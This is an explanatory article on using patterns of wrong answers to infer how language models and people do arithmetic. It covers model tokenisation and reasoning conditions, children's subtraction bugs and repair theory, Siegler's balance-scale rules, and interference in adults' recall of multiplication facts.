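# Inferring how a language model works from the pattern of its errors

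## What can wrong answers reveal that a score cannot?

Error analysis uses wrong answers as evidence about the process that produced them. Psychologists and education researchers developed it largely on school arithmetic, where a pupil who gets six subtractions out of ten right may be careless or may be carefully applying a faulty rule. Researchers now use the same reasoning on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on large amounts of text and do not write the methods they use to answer, so people have to find out afterwards how a model gets from a question to an answer. A score helps little with this because it gives only the share of questions answered correctly and leaves out what the wrong answers were.

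The correct answer to 7 × 8 is 56. Someone who writes 48 may have remembered a neighbouring fact, 6 × 8. The answer 15 comes from adding 7 and 8. The answer 46 has the right last digit and a first digit one too low, which happens when someone works out 28 + 28 and forgets to carry. Someone who writes 57 may be guessing with a rough sense of how large the answer should be. Someone who writes 42 may be giving that answer to every question on the sheet. On a second problem, 4 × 9, the same five people would make errors that match their first ones.

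| What the person does | 7 × 8 (correct: 56) | 4 × 9 (correct: 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers a neighbouring fact | 48 or 63 | 27 or 32 |
| Adds | 15 | 13 |
| Doubles half the product, forgets the carry | 46 | 26 |
| Guesses near the right size | 57 | 35 |
| Gives one answer to everything | 42 | 42 |

All five score none out of two.

### Why correct answers separate mechanisms poorly

The rows of the table differ in *mechanism*, the process inside a person or model that turns a question into an answer. Every mechanism that works gives 56, so a correct answer doesn't show which one produced it. Some adults simply remember that 9 × 8 is 72. Others may take 10 × 8 = 80 and subtract 8. *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries* suggests that this is more common among Americans than among Chinese adults, who learn more of their tables by rote. Psychologists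 disagree about the mechanism even for tiny sums that adults almost never get wrong. Most think adults remember the answers, but Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, defend the possibility that adults count very fast without noticing.

Several cognitive processes can generate the same behaviour, which Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) call a many-to-one mapping problem in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*. They contrast "success-testing", which focuses on whether an animal or machine solves a problem, with "signature-testing", which looks for characteristic errors and biases. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) give an extreme example from computer science. Quicksort and Mergesort are different procedures for sorting a list, but they always return the same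 result, so no number of comparisons between their outputs could tell them apart.

Two people who do well on a test will also have matching results on most questions by chance. If each gets 95% right and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on about 90.25% of the questions and both wrong on 0.25%, so their results will match on 90.5% of the test. Geirhos and colleagues subtract this expected overlap before comparing two systems. When they compared people and image-recognition networks this way, they found that the networks failed on the same pictures as one another more consistently than people did. The overlap between networks and people was close to chance in two of the experiments, one with line drawings and one with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

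Wrong answers distinguish mechanisms better than scores do because "there are more ways to be wrong than to be right", as Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024) write in *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*. They showed people and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, photographs of eyes and asked them to choose which of four words described what the person was thinking or feeling. Both scored lower when the photographs were upside down. When people misread a "threatening" look, they tended to choose "angry" whichever way up the picture was. GPT-4o also chose "angry" for upright pictures, but for inverted ones it switched to "scared", the error people were least likely to make. The errors suggest that the model was processing inverted faces differently, whereas the scores alone would suggest only that inversion makes the task harder for GPT-4o, much as it does for people.

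Two systems with nearly the same score can also differ in this way. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested small language models on 16,991 multiplications. Two versions of Qwen3.5 scored 60.8% and 56.4%. When the lower-scoring version got the tens digit wrong, the wrong and right digits were both odd or both even 92.7% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other version. Random wrong digits would match in this way about 44% of the time. Bolton and colleagues think the two versions may represent numbers differently, though they do not rule out other causes such as differences in training.

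### From an error pattern to a mechanism

The inference behind all of this fits in a sentence. An error pattern supports a mechanism to the extent that this mechanism predicts it and its rivals do not. (Statisticians express the comparison as a ratio of likelihoods.)

Different methods can produce the same wrong answer. A person who misremembers 7 × 8 may answer 48, but so may a person who adds up eights and loses count after six. We therefore need more errors to tell which method the person used. Someone who adds eights will sometimes make an addition mistake and get a number like 46, which isn't in the multiplication table. Someone who recalls the table should rarely give such an answer.

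The choice of questions matters just as much. A person who answers 42 to 7 × 8 may be remembering 7 × 6, but that explanation becomes less likely if they also answer 42 to 4 × 9. Suppose a pupil answers 15 to both 7 × 8 and 6 × 9. The pupil may be adding the numbers or always writing 15. The problem 4 × 9 distinguishes these explanations, because adding gives 13. A *diagnostic item* is a question that an investigator picks because rival mechanisms predict different answers to it.

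Chance can also produce errors that look like remembered neighbours. Psychologists call a wrong answer an operand error if it is in the times table of one of the numbers being multiplied. For 7 × 4, 24 is an operand error because it is in the four times table, whereas 30, the contrasting example in *Contribution of working memory in multiplication fact network in children*, is in neither table. Suppose someone answers 7 × 8 with a random number from 1 to 81. Of the 80 possible wrong answers, 16 are in the seven or eight times table up to nine times, so one wrong answer in five would look like a remembered neighbour even though no memory was involved. A count of operand errors means little without this *chance baseline*. The human rate is far above one in five. Domahs, Domahs and colleagues (2007), in *Neighborhood consistency in mental arithmetic*, report that operand errors make up most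 multiplication errors, and that answers close to the correct one are more likely than distant ones.

When almost every system gets a question wrong, the error is evidence about the question more than about any one system. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) covers AI systems that choose actions without deliberating first. In 141 situations, all 14 competent systems had every fact right and still chose the wrong action. Chance would have produced no such situations, so these errors are not noise. But they cannot distinguish one of the 14 systems from another, because all of them make the same errors.

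### Kinds of mechanism and kinds of mistake

*Recall*, or retrieval, means producing an answer stored from earlier exposure. *Computation* means producing an answer by steps that would also work on problems never seen before. *When is working memory important for arithmetic?* illustrates the difference with 5 + 7. A person can recall that the answer is 12, or compute it, either by adding 5 + 5 = 10 and then 10 + 2 = 12 or by counting on seven from 5.

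A *heuristic* is a shortcut that gives the right answer on many inputs and fails predictably on others. It need not produce a whole answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found single units inside several language models that respond to simple numerical patterns. One unit becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, as in 226 − 68, and makes every number in that range more likely as the answer. Many rough hints like this can together pick out 158. Nikankin and colleagues call the result a "bag of heuristics" and argue that it is neither a memorised table nor the method children learn at school. If they are right, recall and computation are not the only two options to consider.

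A *default answer* is a response that habit, format or training supplies when the question does not determine the answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) deliberately created one in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They trained a model on multiple-choice questions and, for subjects unfamiliar to the model, made the training answer B half the time and C the other half. On new questions, the model favoured the right letter if it knew the subject. The less familiar the subject, the closer its choices came to an even split between B and C, whatever the question was.

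*Confabulation* is a fluent, specific answer that a person or model makes up where knowledge is missing. Some researchers also require that the answer change when the question is asked again, which is the key test in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a post by OATML, a machine-learning group at Oxford. This separates confabulation from a false fact that the model learned in training and repeats every time. The post also warns that there is no reason to expect one mechanism behind the different kinds of error, even though people call nearly all of them "hallucination".

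Mistakes also differ in how stable they are. A *bug* is a stable fault in a procedure, which gives the same kind of wrong answer each time it applies. *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (Brown and Burton, 1978) introduced the term to explain why a pupil makes a mistake as well as identify it. A *slip* is an occasional error in carrying out a procedure that the person or model otherwise follows correctly. The two can look identical on a single question. A pupil who believes that one never carries, and so needs a lesson on carrying, gets 46 for 28 + 28 today, 46 again next week, and 26 for 18 + 18. A pupil who knows how to carry but was distracted gets 46 for 28 + 28 today and 56 next week.

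*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a language model's error into a part that stays the same across repeated attempts and a part that varies, and reports the varying part as a fraction of the total. At 0 the model makes the same mistake every time, and at 1 its errors are random. The fraction is separate from the error rate, so a model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become more erratic. A low fraction does not prove that there is a bug, because a wrongly memorized fact or a default answer produces errors that are just as stable.

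### How a language model writes an answer

A language model reads and writes text in units called *tokens*. A token may be a word, part of a word, or one or more digits. Bolton and colleagues point out that Llama 3, a model from Meta, has a single token for each whole number of up to three digits, while the Qwen models read numbers one digit at a time. Llama 3 therefore reads 347 as one token, not as a 3, a 4 and a 7, and an answer with one digit wrong is just a different token.

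*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes how a model produces an answer. The model turns the tokens of the question into internal numerical representations and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule then picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats with the longer text. An error can enter at any of these stages.

The answer therefore appears from left to right, which is awkward for arithmetic. On paper, people add from the right, so that each carry is ready when they reach the next column. A model that answers at once has to write the first digit first, but that digit can depend on the last digits of the question. For example, 4,996 + 5,003 is 9,999, while 4,996 + 5,004 is 10,000. To get both sums right, the model must take the last digits into account before it writes anything.

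The program can always take the token with the highest score, or it can draw at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen. With random drawing, the same model may answer 56 on one attempt and 54 on the next, so a single sampled answer cannot show whether an error is a bug or a slip. Always taking the top token does not solve the problem, because a wrong answer that scores only slightly higher than the right one will then appear every time and look like a bug. Stronger evidence of a bug is the same fault appearing on other problems.

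The scores come from training, which usually has two stages. The model first learns to predict text in very large and varied collections. Developers then train it further on a narrower set of examples, such as instructions with suitable responses, which is called *fine-tuning*. During the first stage, the model could memorize a multiplication fact that appears on thousands of web pages. The even split between B and C in the experiment by Kang and colleagues came from fine-tuning.

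### Three ways to ask the question

Researchers test models under three conditions, and the mechanism that produces the answer may differ between them. In the *answer-only* condition, the model must answer immediately. With *written reasoning*, it can first write out intermediate steps. With *tools*, it can hand the work to another program, for instance by writing and running code.

A tester can ask a model for only the answer, but the model does not always comply. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a study of long additions, made such a request with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 models not to show any working under any circumstances, and on school mathematics the models still answered at length a third of the time. A tester can instead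 force a direct answer by writing its opening into the model's reply and cutting the model off after at most 16 more tokens. On competition mathematics questions that models had answered at length after a plain request, they were right 38.0% of the time, but only 17.7% of the time when Ariel and colleagues forced a direct answer. A set of supposedly direct answers can therefore mix two mechanisms, and its error pattern will blend both. The problem is growing, because the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off.

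Written reasoning changes the task because the model can note down a carry and read it again later, which largely removes the difficulty of starting with the first digit. Written steps also account for most of the gains in capability since GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, according to Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Errors in answer-only tests are therefore evidence about a part of the system that has improved more slowly than the whole. However, *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some calculations go worse with written steps around them. When models were given calculations on their own that they had previously got wrong in the middle of written solutions, they did significantly better. Some of the original errors would have been slips that a second attempt would fix anyway, so the size of the effect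 is hard to judge.

We also can't learn which method a model used simply by asking it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) followed the internal activity of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. But when researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic thinks the model learned to explain arithmetic from texts that people wrote, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

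A model that can use tools can give a wrong answer without making an arithmetic error. Bie and colleagues also tested a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually added the numbers with a short script and did much better than the models that could not run code. It still gave some wrong sums, either because it had not used the tool or because it had miscopied the script's correct result.

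## How were children's faulty procedures inferred from their mistakes?

The search for bugs began with computer tutors in the 1970s. To help a pupil who gave a wrong answer, a tutoring program had to work out what the pupil had done. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a boy whose teacher believed for much of a school year that he answered at random. He wrote 114 for 923 + 481 and 28,991 for 27,493 + 1,509. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the units digit. In a word problem, he correctly chose to add 2,975 and 1,828, but his usual mistake gave 3,191. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

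The boy did the same in multiplication. For 68 × 46, he multiplied 8 by 6, got 48 and wrote the 4, then multiplied 6 by 4, got 24 and wrote the 2, for an answer of 24. Finding the same fault in both operations is good evidence of a mechanism, because addition and multiplication share little besides the carrying step. He got 17 + 8 right, although it involves a carry. Brown and colleagues suspect that he did small sums differently, perhaps by counting on his fingers.

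### Subtraction as a network of parts

Brown and Burton described a skill as a network of smaller procedures that use one another. Subtraction uses a procedure for working through the columns, which uses others for finding the difference between two digits, for borrowing, and for changing a 0 to a 9 when the borrow passes over it. Each part has a correct version and, on average, two or three faulty ones. The program can replace a correct part with a faulty one and run the whole network to produce the answers a pupil with that bug would give.

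To diagnose a pupil, the program then tries the bugs, alone and in combination, and keeps those that reproduce the pupil's answers. In 1977 a run through the single and multiple bugs for addition and subtraction took about two seconds of computer time. Different bugs in the network lead to more than twenty different answers to the single problem 15,300 − 9,522.

A bug predicts which digits a pupil will write, as well as whether the answer will be wrong. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, describes a pupil who, when borrowing, skips any 0 and takes from the next column instead. Describing this pupil as weak at borrowing across zero would predict only a wrong answer to 305 − 117 and a right one to 315 − 117. The bug predicts the answers themselves, 98 and 198. It also accounts for the pupil's answer of 4,873 to 7,002 − 239, where the pupil borrowed three times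 and took all three from the 7. The same pupil wrote 24 for 34 − 14, which needs no borrowing, so VanLehn adds another bug, in which the pupil writes the repeated digit instead of 0 when the two digits in a column are equal.

### Which problems distinguish two bugs

In the most common subtraction bug, called Smaller-From-Larger, the pupil subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. On 342 − 178, this gives 8 − 2 = 6 in the ones, 7 − 4 = 3 in the tens and 3 − 1 = 2 in the hundreds, so the pupil writes 236 instead of 164.

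A rival bug is Borrow-No-Decrement, in which the pupil adds ten to the top digit when necessary but never takes one from the next column. On 342 − 178 the columns become 12 − 8 = 4, 14 − 7 = 7 and 3 − 1 = 2, and the answer is 274. The two bugs give different answers to this problem but the same answer, 45, to 63 − 28. In the units column, a pupil with Borrow-No-Decrement works out 13 − 8 = 5 and a pupil with the other bug works out 8 − 3 = 5, and both then work out 6 − 2 = 4. The two methods agree in any column where the bottom digit is exactly five more than the top one, so a test whose borrowing columns were all like this could not tell the pupils apart, however long it was.

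More bugs make the choice of problems harder.

| Bug | What the pupil does | 63 − 28 | 342 − 178 | 305 − 117 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Subtracts correctly | 35 | 164 | 188 |
| Smaller-From-Larger | Ignores which digit is on top | 45 | 236 | 212 |
| Borrow-No-Decrement | Adds ten but takes nothing away | 45 | 274 | 298 |
| Zero-Instead-of-Borrow | Writes 0 where a borrow is due | 40 | 200 | 200 |
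| Always-Borrow-Left | Borrows from the leftmost column | 35 | 74 | 98 |
| Borrow-Across-Zero | Skips any 0 when borrowing | 35 | 164 | 98 |

No single column of answers separates all six pupils. The last two problems together do.

People are not naturally good at choosing problems that distinguish one bug from another. BUGGY was also the name of a game in which the computer played a pupil with a hidden bug, and teachers set it problems until they thought they had found it. One team saw the pupil answer 13 to 17 + 5. They tried 18 + 6 and 43 + 79, and decided that the pupil was adding the carried digit to the units digit and writing the result in the same column. They then had to answer 21 + 39 as the pupil would. Their rule gives 51, but the pupil's answer was 15. They had tested their idea only on problems much like the first one. When they tried 51 + 1,707, the pupil answered 21, which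 is the sum of all the digits in the problem. Both rules give 13 for 17 + 5, 15 for 18 + 6 and 23 for 43 + 79.

### How many pupils had a bug

Brown and Burton tried their diagnostic program on 1,300 pupils and a database of 20,000 test items. Burton then wrote a more capable version, DEBUGGY. VanLehn reports that it could explain 375 of 1,147 subtraction tests (33%) by a bug or a set of bugs. The other 67% include tests from pupils who could subtract, so they are not all failures of the method.

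*Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (VanLehn, 1987) gives figures by school grade that make the failures easier to see. The last row below is 100% minus the other two rows.

| | Third grade | Fourth grade | Fifth grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable bugs | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| No bugs | 19% | 39% | 60% |
| Neither | 32% | 34% | 27% |

Roughly three pupils in ten therefore made errors that no stable bug explained. The method worked best on beginners. Among pupils who had not yet mastered subtraction, stable bugs explained the errors of 60% of third graders but only about a third of fifth graders.

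Some of the 375 diagnoses are also more trustworthy than others. Smaller-From-Larger on its own accounts for 103. The diagnoses included 134 different bugs or sets of bugs, and 99 of these fitted only one pupil each. A program that may combine bugs freely has thousands of combinations to try, and some will fit by luck. To guard against this, a bug has to account for a whole test, digit by digit. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, argue that random errors would very rarely meet this requirement. Their argument is strong for a bug that many children show, but weaker for a combination that only one child shows.

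The list of bugs can also be too short. While testing a later theory, VanLehn added 44 bugs to DEBUGGY's list, mainly so that the program could recognise the theory's output. When the program reanalysed the children's tests, it found six of the new bugs, two of them in seven children each. A pupil whom the program cannot diagnose may therefore be following a regular procedure that nobody has thought of. *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* (2018) describes a system that infers faulty procedures from pupils' answers without needing people to list the bugs beforehand.

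### Where bugs come from

A list of bugs describes what pupils do but doesn't explain why. No teacher teaches Smaller-From-Larger. Brown and VanLehn proposed that pupils invent their bugs when they get stuck. In their account, a pupil follows an incomplete procedure until it calls for a step the pupil believes is impossible, such as taking 8 from 2. This is called an *impasse*. A computer program would stop there, but a child taking a test usually does something to keep going, which Brown and VanLehn call a *repair*.

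Suppose a pupil who has never learned to borrow tries to solve 342 − 178. The pupil reaches an impasse in the ones column, and each repair leads to a different bug.

| Repair | Resulting bug | Answer to 342 − 178 |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the column | Blank-Instead-of-Borrow | 2, with the other places blank |
| Give up on the problem | Doesn't-Borrow | Nothing |
| Swap the two digits | Smaller-From-Larger | 236 |
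| Go back to counting | Zero-Instead-of-Borrow | 200 |

The last repair relies on a small child's understanding of subtraction as taking things away. If you have two apples and someone takes eight, you have none left.

The theory's main assumption is that any repair can follow any impasse. For example, a pupil who has learned to take one from the next column but not to add ten to the current one also gets stuck, and swapping the digits now gives 146. The assumption makes the theory easier to refute, because if Brown and VanLehn add a repair to explain one awkward bug, the theory must also predict what happens when pupils use that repair at every other impasse.

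To generate the incomplete procedures, they wrote out correct subtraction as twelve rules and deleted one at a time. This produced 33 procedures. In September 1979, 16 of them were known bugs, and by December 21 were. The theory had therefore predicted some bugs before anyone found them. But 89 bugs were known by then, so the theory left most of them unexplained.

### Bugs that nobody has

A program that generated every conceivable way of subtracting would include every bug that children have shown, including all 89, but it would explain none of them. A theory of errors therefore has to rule out the errors that will not happen. Brown and VanLehn call a procedure a *star-bug* if experts consider it too absurd for any pupil to follow. The name comes from linguistics, where a star marks a sentence that no native speaker would accept.

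One star-bug gives 2,787 for 3,075 − 1,298. A pupil with this bug would borrow correctly from a 0, the hard case, but would forget to take one away from any other digit when borrowing from it. Deleting a single rule from correct subtraction produces this procedure. Brown and VanLehn block it by not allowing a general rule to be deleted while a special case of it remains, reasoning that children learn the general rule first.

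Brown and VanLehn also assumed that pupils reject a repair if the result looks wrong, for example because it leaves a gap in the middle of the answer. This assumption blocks another star-bug, and they kept it even though it also blocks Blank-Instead-of-Borrow, a bug that real children show. They also tried letting impasses arise under nine extra conditions, such as a 0 at the top of a column. This raised the number of known bugs covered to 43, but the theory then generated about 180 procedures, and they did not know how many were absurd. They left the extension out because they had chosen the nine conditions to fit the data.

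The weak point is that star-bugs depend on opinion. No set of tests, however large, can prove that an error never occurs, and some of the most informative bugs are rare.

VanLehn used star-bugs, faulty procedures that experts doubt any child would follow, to test a theory of how children learn subtraction. A child with the bug Always-Borrow-Left borrows from the leftmost column, wherever the borrowing starts. The textbooks introduced borrowing with two-column problems such as 65 − 19, where the correct column to borrow from is both the next one to the left and the leftmost one, so a child who learns from examples could infer either rule. That column is also the tens column, yet no child seems to infer the star-bug of always borrowing from the tens. The theory has to explain why children infer the leftmost rule but not the tens rule, when the examples fit both.

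VanLehn's 1983 theory generated 49 bugs. Of these, 25 were among the 76 bugs that children had shown in the 1,147 tests, and 7 were star-bugs. By the same count, the 1980 theory covered 12 of the 76, and a rival model by Richard Young and Tim O'Shea covered 10. Young and O'Shea's model produced some bugs that the other theories missed, such as writing 4 for 0 − 4, by including a rule for each. VanLehn objects that this restates the data instead of explaining it.

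### Bugs that come and go

Many children's bugs were not permanent. A pupil would show one bug consistently on a test and a different one, just as consistently, a few days later. Brown and VanLehn recall that their first reaction was "shock and disbelief". The comparison with computer programs had suggested that bugs would be permanent, since a faulty line of code stays faulty until someone changes it.

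Repair theory can explain why a pupil's mistakes vary. The gap in the pupil's knowledge stays the same, but the pupil may choose a different repair each time. A pupil who has seen only two-column borrowing may look for a column to borrow from that is both next to the current one and leftmost. In 365 − 109 there is no such column. The pupil may then borrow from the leftmost column and get 166, borrow from the next column and get 256, which is correct, or take nothing from any column and get 266.

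VanLehn reproduces a test on which one pupil did all three. The pupil took nothing away on three problems, borrowed correctly on two, and then borrowed from the leftmost column on seven more, with a few slips as well. Someone marking this test might conclude that the pupil was careless or guessing. DEBUGGY would not diagnose the pupil either, because it looks for a bug that holds throughout the test. Some of the pupils it could not diagnose may therefore have been systematic, but Brown and VanLehn had found only a few such cases by hand, so we can't say how many.

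The theory also predicts that a pupil will alternate between two bugs only if both are repairs to the same impasse, which distinguishes switching from guessing. VanLehn considers it a striking success that the theory predicted switching before there was evidence of it. However, the 1980 paper already mentions anecdotal cases, so the prediction was not made entirely without evidence.

Other bugs last. Pupils who took a second test two days later often showed the same bug, and some still had it after six months. Repair theory has more difficulty explaining these bugs, since a pupil who improvises has no reason to choose the same repair every time. VanLehn later suggested that some children learn from their own repaired answers as if these were a teacher's examples, so a repair improvised during a test becomes part of what the child knows.

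### When there are only three possible answers

A wrong answer to a subtraction problem has several digits, and each can help show how the child got that answer. Many tasks allow only a few answers, so one wrong answer reveals much less. In 1976 the psychologist Robert Siegler published a method for such tasks that gets most of its information from the choice of questions.

Siegler used a balance scale, a beam with pegs at equal distances on either side of the centre. The experimenter puts identical weights on the pegs while holding the beam still, and asks the child whether the left side will go down, the right side will go down, or the beam will balance. The correct method is to multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the results. Siegler proposed that children follow one of four rules:

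- **Rule I:** Compare the number of weights and ignore distance.
- **Rule II:** Compare the number of weights, and use distance only if the weights are equal.
- **Rule III:** Consider both, but guess when one side has more weight and the other has more distance.
- **Rule IV:** Multiply weight by distance.

Siegler then chose six types of problem so that each rule would produce its own pattern of success and failure. In the examples below, "4 at 2" means four weights on the second peg from the centre.

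| Problem type | Example (left; right) | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything equal | 3 at 2; 3 at 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only weight differs | 4 at 2; 2 at 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only distance differs | 3 at 1; 3 at 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Conflict, heavier side falls | 4 at 2; 2 at 3 | 100% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Conflict, farther side falls | 3 at 1; 2 at 4 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
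| Conflict, beam balances | 3 at 2; 2 at 3 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |

On the problems in the fourth row, children who follow Rule III should do worse than those who follow Rule I, even though they understand more, because they realise that distance matters but don't know how to combine it with weight. A score on this row alone would therefore rank the children in the wrong order. A child's specific wrong answers also help distinguish a rule from guessing. When only distance differs, a child following Rule I should always say that the beam will balance, whereas a child who is guessing will often choose the wrong side.

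The method can only distinguish rules that the investigator has thought of. Suppose a child adds weight and distance instead of multiplying them. Adding gives the same prediction as multiplying in every example in the table, so this child would appear to follow Rule IV. The predictions differ when there are 4 weights at distance 1 on the left and 2 weights at distance 2 on the right. The products are both 4, so the beam balances, but the sums are 5 and 4, so the child who adds will say that the left side goes down. Even a perfect match to a rule does not prove that the child has it in mind, since simple neural networks can make similar errors without anyone programming rules into them.

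### Allowing for slips and lucky guesses

Pupils' answers rarely match a predicted pattern exactly, because pupils misremember number facts, miscopy digits and sometimes guess correctly. Later researchers therefore estimated probabilities instead of looking for an exact match.

Tatsuoka, Birenbaum and colleagues studied faulty rules in arithmetic with positive and negative numbers, taking BUGGY as a forerunner. Kikumi Tatsuoka developed this work into a method called *rule space*. Each faulty rule produces a pattern of right and wrong answers. The method plots each pattern as a point, with one axis for the pupil's overall ability and another for how unusual the pattern is at that ability. For example, a pattern is unusual if the pupil gets hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Slips move pupils slightly away from the point for their rule, so the method assigns each pupil to the rule with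 the closest point, after allowing for how far slips usually scatter pupils.

*Cognitive diagnosis models* are a related family of statistical methods. The investigator first lists the skills each question requires. In one of the simplest models, a pupil with all the required skills answers correctly unless they slip, and a pupil who lacks any of them answers correctly only by luck. Suppose the chance of a slip is 10% and the chance of a lucky answer is 5%. A pupil correctly answers one subtraction problem that needs no borrowing and misses two that do. If the pupil can subtract and borrow, the probability of this result is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. If the pupil can subtract but cannot borrow, it is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.81, which is about 90 times as high.

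This handles slips far better than an exact match, but the basic models use only whether each answer is right or wrong. A pupil who follows Smaller-From-Larger and one who follows Borrow-No-Decrement both get every problem that requires borrowing wrong and every other problem right. Their right-or-wrong marks are therefore identical on any subtraction test, and collecting more marks won't distinguish them. Their written answers can differ, though. For 342 − 178, the first pupil writes 236 and the second writes 274.

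## How do errors of recall differ from errors of calculation in people?

Most adults answer 4 × 7 in about a second and cannot report any steps, so researchers have no written work to check for a bug, as they do with subtraction. When psychologists tell them to hurry, adults still get roughly one such problem in ten wrong. Either they recalled the wrong product, or they miscalculated too quickly to notice.

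### Five kinds of wrong product

In *A Model for Associative Multiplication*, Christianson and Becker sort the errors into five classes. The percentages come from adults whom Girelli and colleagues tested in 1996.

| Class | What the wrong answer is | Example for 4 × 7 | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operand | Right for a problem that shares one of the numbers | 21 (3 × 7) | 66.4% |
| Close miss | Within 10% of the right answer | 29 | 20.0% |
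| Non-table | Not in the multiplication table | 17 | 6.7% |
| Table | Right for a problem with both numbers changed | 25 (5 × 5) | 3.9% |
| Operation | Right for a different operation | 11 (4 + 7) | 3.0% |

Some answers fit two classes. If the correct answer is 28, an answer of 27 is within 10%, but it is also 3 × 9. Someone who answers 9 to 3 × 6 may have added the numbers or remembered 3 × 3. The shares of the small classes therefore depend partly on which class a researcher checks first. The two largest classes cannot overlap in problems up to 9 × 9, because changing one of the numbers changes the product by at least a ninth, or 11%, which is outside the 10% limit.

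Other studies give different figures for the largest class, operand errors. Soltanlou, Pixner and Nuerk (2015), in *Contribution of working memory in multiplication fact network in children*, cite earlier work in which these made up about 87.5% of adults' errors and 75.7% of children's. Zimmerman, Shalom and colleagues (2016), in *Arithmetic on Your Phone*, collected more than 90,000 answers from 513 users of a game and found only 43%. But they counted only answers to the four neighbouring problems, which for 7 × 5 are 6 × 5, 8 × 5, 7 × 4 and 7 × 6, and their users typed the answers, so some errors may be typing mistakes. Errors that gave one of the four numbers closest to the right answer, such as 34 or 36 for 7 × 5, were much rarer, although there were just as many ways to make them.

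### Interference between neighbouring facts

Jamie Campbell and D. J. Graham proposed in 1985 that the pattern comes from how people store the multiplication table. In their account, memory links each problem to several possible answers, and each answer to several problems. Reading 7 × 3 activates the answers that go with 7 (14, 21, 28 and so on) and those that go with 3 (6, 9, 12 and so on). The right answer, 21, usually becomes the most active because both numbers lead to it. The neighbouring answers are active too, and this *network interference* slows the person down or occasionally leads them to give one of those answers instead.

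The account predicts that wrong answers will nearly always be correct answers to other multiplication problems. *Time Course of Error Priming in Number-Fact Retrieval* (Campbell and Clark, 1989) reports four experimental conditions in which 90% to 94% of adults' errors were correct answers to other problems in the test. The problems from 2 × 2 = 4 to 9 × 9 = 81 have only 31 different products, so wrong answers drawn at random from that range would be one of these products about 39% of the time.

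However, someone who works out 7 × 8 by adding eights and loses count can also get a neighbouring product, such as 48, so the high share of operand errors is weaker evidence for recall than it seems.

Asking people to judge answers instead of producing them helps a little in telling errors of recall from errors of calculation. Soltanlou and colleagues showed 71 children multiplication problems with an answer already filled in. In third grade, the children wrongly accepted 7.7% of false answers from the multiplication table of one of the numbers, such as 6 × 3 = 21, and 4.2% of other false answers, such as 6 × 3 = 13. Both kinds of false answer were equally far from the right answer on average, so closeness does not explain the difference. The difference was about the same size a year later. But a child who checks 6 × 3 by adding could also miscount and arrive at 21.

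The tens digit of a wrong answer is a better clue to whether it was recalled or calculated. Kraut and Pixner (2022) report in *Language does arithmetic* that adults are more likely to accept 12 than 24 as the answer to 3 × 6. Both are six away from 18, but only 12 has the same tens digit. Losing count of the sixes would not explain this difference, but recalling the answer from a memory that stores tens and units separately would.

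Kraut and Pixner then asked 46 third-graders to choose between the right answer and a wrong one. Italian, like English, names the tens first, but German calls 23 "three and twenty". When the wrong answer had the right tens digit, whether it appeared in the multiplication table mattered more to the Italian-speaking children than to the German-speaking ones. The way a language names numbers seems to affect which wrong products are tempting, as we would expect if people remember the table partly in words. This evidence alone doesn't rule out calculation, since people also count in words.

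### Wrong answers that come from earlier problems

If operand errors come from memory, it should be possible to cause them. Someone who has just worked on 6 × 7 should be more likely to answer 42 to 6 × 8, because 42 is still active in memory. Psychologists call this *error priming*. In earlier experiments, Campbell found that he could make particular errors much more common, or nearly eliminate them, by changing which problems people saw first. The effect was strongest on problems related to the earlier ones, so people were not simply repeating recent numbers.

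Campbell and Clark measured how long priming lasts. They gave 192 students blocks of 31 problems in random order, with a different product for each problem. If a student answers 42 to 6 × 8, the problem 6 × 7 is somewhere else in the block, and by chance it is equally likely to be at any of the other 30 positions. The chance that it came immediately before the error is 1 in 30, and so is the chance that it came exactly five problems before. If the problem whose answer matches the error appears at some position more often than this, that is evidence of priming.

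Over the ten problems before an error, matches were 35% to 72% more common than chance, depending on the condition. The effect peaked at two to three times the chance rate about 30 seconds after the student had given the answer, and then disappeared.

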